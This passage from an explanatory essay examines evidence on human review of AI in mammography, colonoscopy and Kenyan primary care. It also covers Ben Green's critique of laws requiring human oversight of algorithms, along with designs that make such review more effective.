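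*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the trial's final results in The Lancet in January 2026. It counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened without AI. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the AI group was no worse off. Screening found 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without, and it correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups. Many Swedish regions have begun using the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

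MASAI is strong evidence that software can replace the second radiologist on most scans. It can't show whether the first radiologist improves the result, because a radiologist read every scan in both groups. It also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women were treated for harmless cancers.

Doctors also did better with AI assistance in colonoscopy trials. In one trial of 685 patients, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8 percent of patients with AI and 40.4 percent without (Sánchez). But using AI may weaken the skill that a reviewer needs. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, comparing the colonoscopies they did without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted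 the study, said the drop surprised him and attributed it partly to overreliance.

The Polish study covered only three months on each side of the change and didn't assign patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. If doctors did lose skill, that matters for review because a reviewer has to be able to find what the software missed. Suppose the software errs 1 percent of the time, and a reviewer corrects 60 percent of its errors and overturns 0.5 percent of its correct results. She lowers the error rate to about 0.9 percent. If she corrected only 48 percent of its errors, a drop of a fifth and roughly the size of the Polish decline, the error rate would be about 1.02 percent, slightly worse than with no reviewer. Hospitals could slow such a decline, at no risk to patients, by having doctors regularly read stored scans without the software.

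*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a Kenyan trial in which software reviewed the work of human clinicians. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the country's primary care, to work with or without the software. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read officers' electronic notes in the background and alert them to possible mistakes, at a cost of about four cents a patient. An officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) about a child she would ordinarily have sent home. The tool prompted her to refer him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis.

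Among more than 9,000 patients, treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2 percent of those whose officers had the AI and 2.0 percent of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the AI, but either difference could be due to chance. In an earlier study of the same tool, officers using it made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025)). Most patients in primary care recover anyway, so reducing errors may not measurably improve their health. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest improvement, according to Epocrates.

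The trial also measured how officers in a real clinic used their power to make the final decision, which few studies have done. Experts examined 1,000 of the most serious alerts and rated the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 percent of them. The officers ignored 23 percent of the alerts and followed 57 percent only in part. The experts thought the officers' choice was unjustified in 72 percent of cases. Some officers may have had unrecorded reasons, such as a patient who couldn't pay for the test. Even so, the clinics seem to have lost much of the AI's benefit because officers didn't fully follow its advice.

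There is less sign of blind deference to AI in patient care than in laboratory studies. In a randomized trial of a chatbot that prepared patients for specialist appointments, researchers compared doctors' notes written with and without the chatbot's help and couldn't tell them apart (*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*). The doctors apparently didn't copy the chatbot's assessments, but the result would be the same if they had hardly read them.

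### Does required oversight legitimize bad systems?

The law and policy scholar Ben Green thinks that a rule requiring human review can be worse than useless. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents, mostly laws, bills and official guidance. His argument runs as follows:

1. These policies let governments use algorithms for serious decisions, provided that a human oversees them.
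2. Most evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably. They follow bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm they often make the decision worse.
3. The requirement therefore reassures the public without fixing the algorithm.
4. When something goes wrong, officials and vendors can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

Green's example of false reassurance is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The court let judges see a score predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that one that does change sentences needs to be good enough to do so.

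He cites Detroit as an example of shifted blame. Police there arrested a man based on a false match by facial recognition software. The vendors blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

Green's evidence comes largely from judges, police officers and volunteers using simple predictive scores, so it may not apply to a radiologist with a good detection tool. But he foresaw the weakness of the insurance laws that forbid denials based "solely" on AI. A doctor might satisfy them even by signing off as quickly as the Cigna doctors did.

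One reply is that an average error rate hides the rare or novel failures that a reviewer is meant to catch. A program that errs 1 percent of the time might err 40 percent of the time in the week after a hospital changes its scanners, and then almost any attentive reviewer would help. Green cites a study of a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But hospitals used Epic's sepsis model without noticing how many cases it missed, because each clinician saw only one patient at a time. Reviewers are probably good at catching absurd results, but finding a consistent, plausible error takes an audit of many cases.

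Reviewers can also supply context. A doctor may know that her patient lives alone and won't manage a complicated treatment, which the software can't account for if nobody entered it. This is a good reason to keep humans in decisions that depend on what a particular patient wants, but a weak reason to have them read screening scans. But Green cautions that algorithms change what people attend to. In experiments, judges and others who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk, and less to other considerations, than they otherwise would.

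Requiring a human signature may also deter misuse, because a doctor can refuse to sign, as the California anesthesiologists refused to take part, or talk to reporters, as a former Cigna doctor did. Trials of diagnostic accuracy would not measure that benefit.

The remaining argument for a human reviewer is that it keeps somebody answerable, which patients may value even if it doesn't raise accuracy. In the first example, though, the reviewer adds 18.5 errors per 1,000 cases, and patients could have somebody answerable with fewer errors. A named doctor could answer for the system as a whole, with the power to set its limits, audit a sample of its results and switch it off, much as named solicitors answer for Garfield AI's letters in England. She could still lose her licence, but she wouldn't be overruling correct results in individual cases. Patients would no longer have someone who had looked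 at their own case, which seems a small loss for a routine scan and a large one for a decision about whether to operate.

Green would keep humans involved. He proposes that, before using an algorithm, an agency justify in writing why it suits the decision, show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works, and win public approval. Very few hospitals or law firms could produce such evidence about their own oversight today.

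### Which kinds of review work best

The best results in care come from dividing the work. In MASAI, the software selected which scans needed a second radiologist. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. They warn that this is only an association, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. The risk of sorting cases is that nobody looks carefully at the ones the software rates as easy, so someone has to check a random sample of them.

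Another good design keeps the human and AI opinions independent. In a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. A panel then discussed any scan that the AI had scored as high risk, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than two radiologists alone, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. It takes more work than MASAI's method. A less laborious version asks the reviewer to record her own answer before she sees the software's, as ICLR now asks of its reviewers, and draws her attention to disagreements. Green cites experiments in which recording an answer first helped, and Liu and Wu's best group recorded answers first and had disagreements pointed out to them.

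Review also seems to work better when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. A doctor can inspect a marked spot on a colon wall in seconds, but she has to redo most of the reasoning to check a fluently written diagnosis. Sánchez hypothesizes that this difference explains why AI has helped doctors more with images than with written cases. An engineer's hand calculation and a computer-checked proof also fit this pattern.

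The evidence on AI explanations is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over unaided humans when the AI explained its answers, but the studies that Green and Sánchez review suggest that explanations can raise trust in wrong answers. Both could be true, because people who trust the software more will do better as long as it is usually right. Explanations are therefore useful for getting doctors to accept good advice, but much less useful for getting them to reject bad advice, as the law expects reviewers to do.

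A hospital could measure *c* and *o* for its own reviews by recording the doctor's first opinion, the software's answer and the final decision, then comparing all three with what the patient turned out to have. But a clinic that reviews 2,000 cases a year with software that errs 1 percent of the time would see only about 20 errors, too few to distinguish a reviewer who corrects half of them from one who corrects a third. Clinics that size or smaller would have to pool their records.
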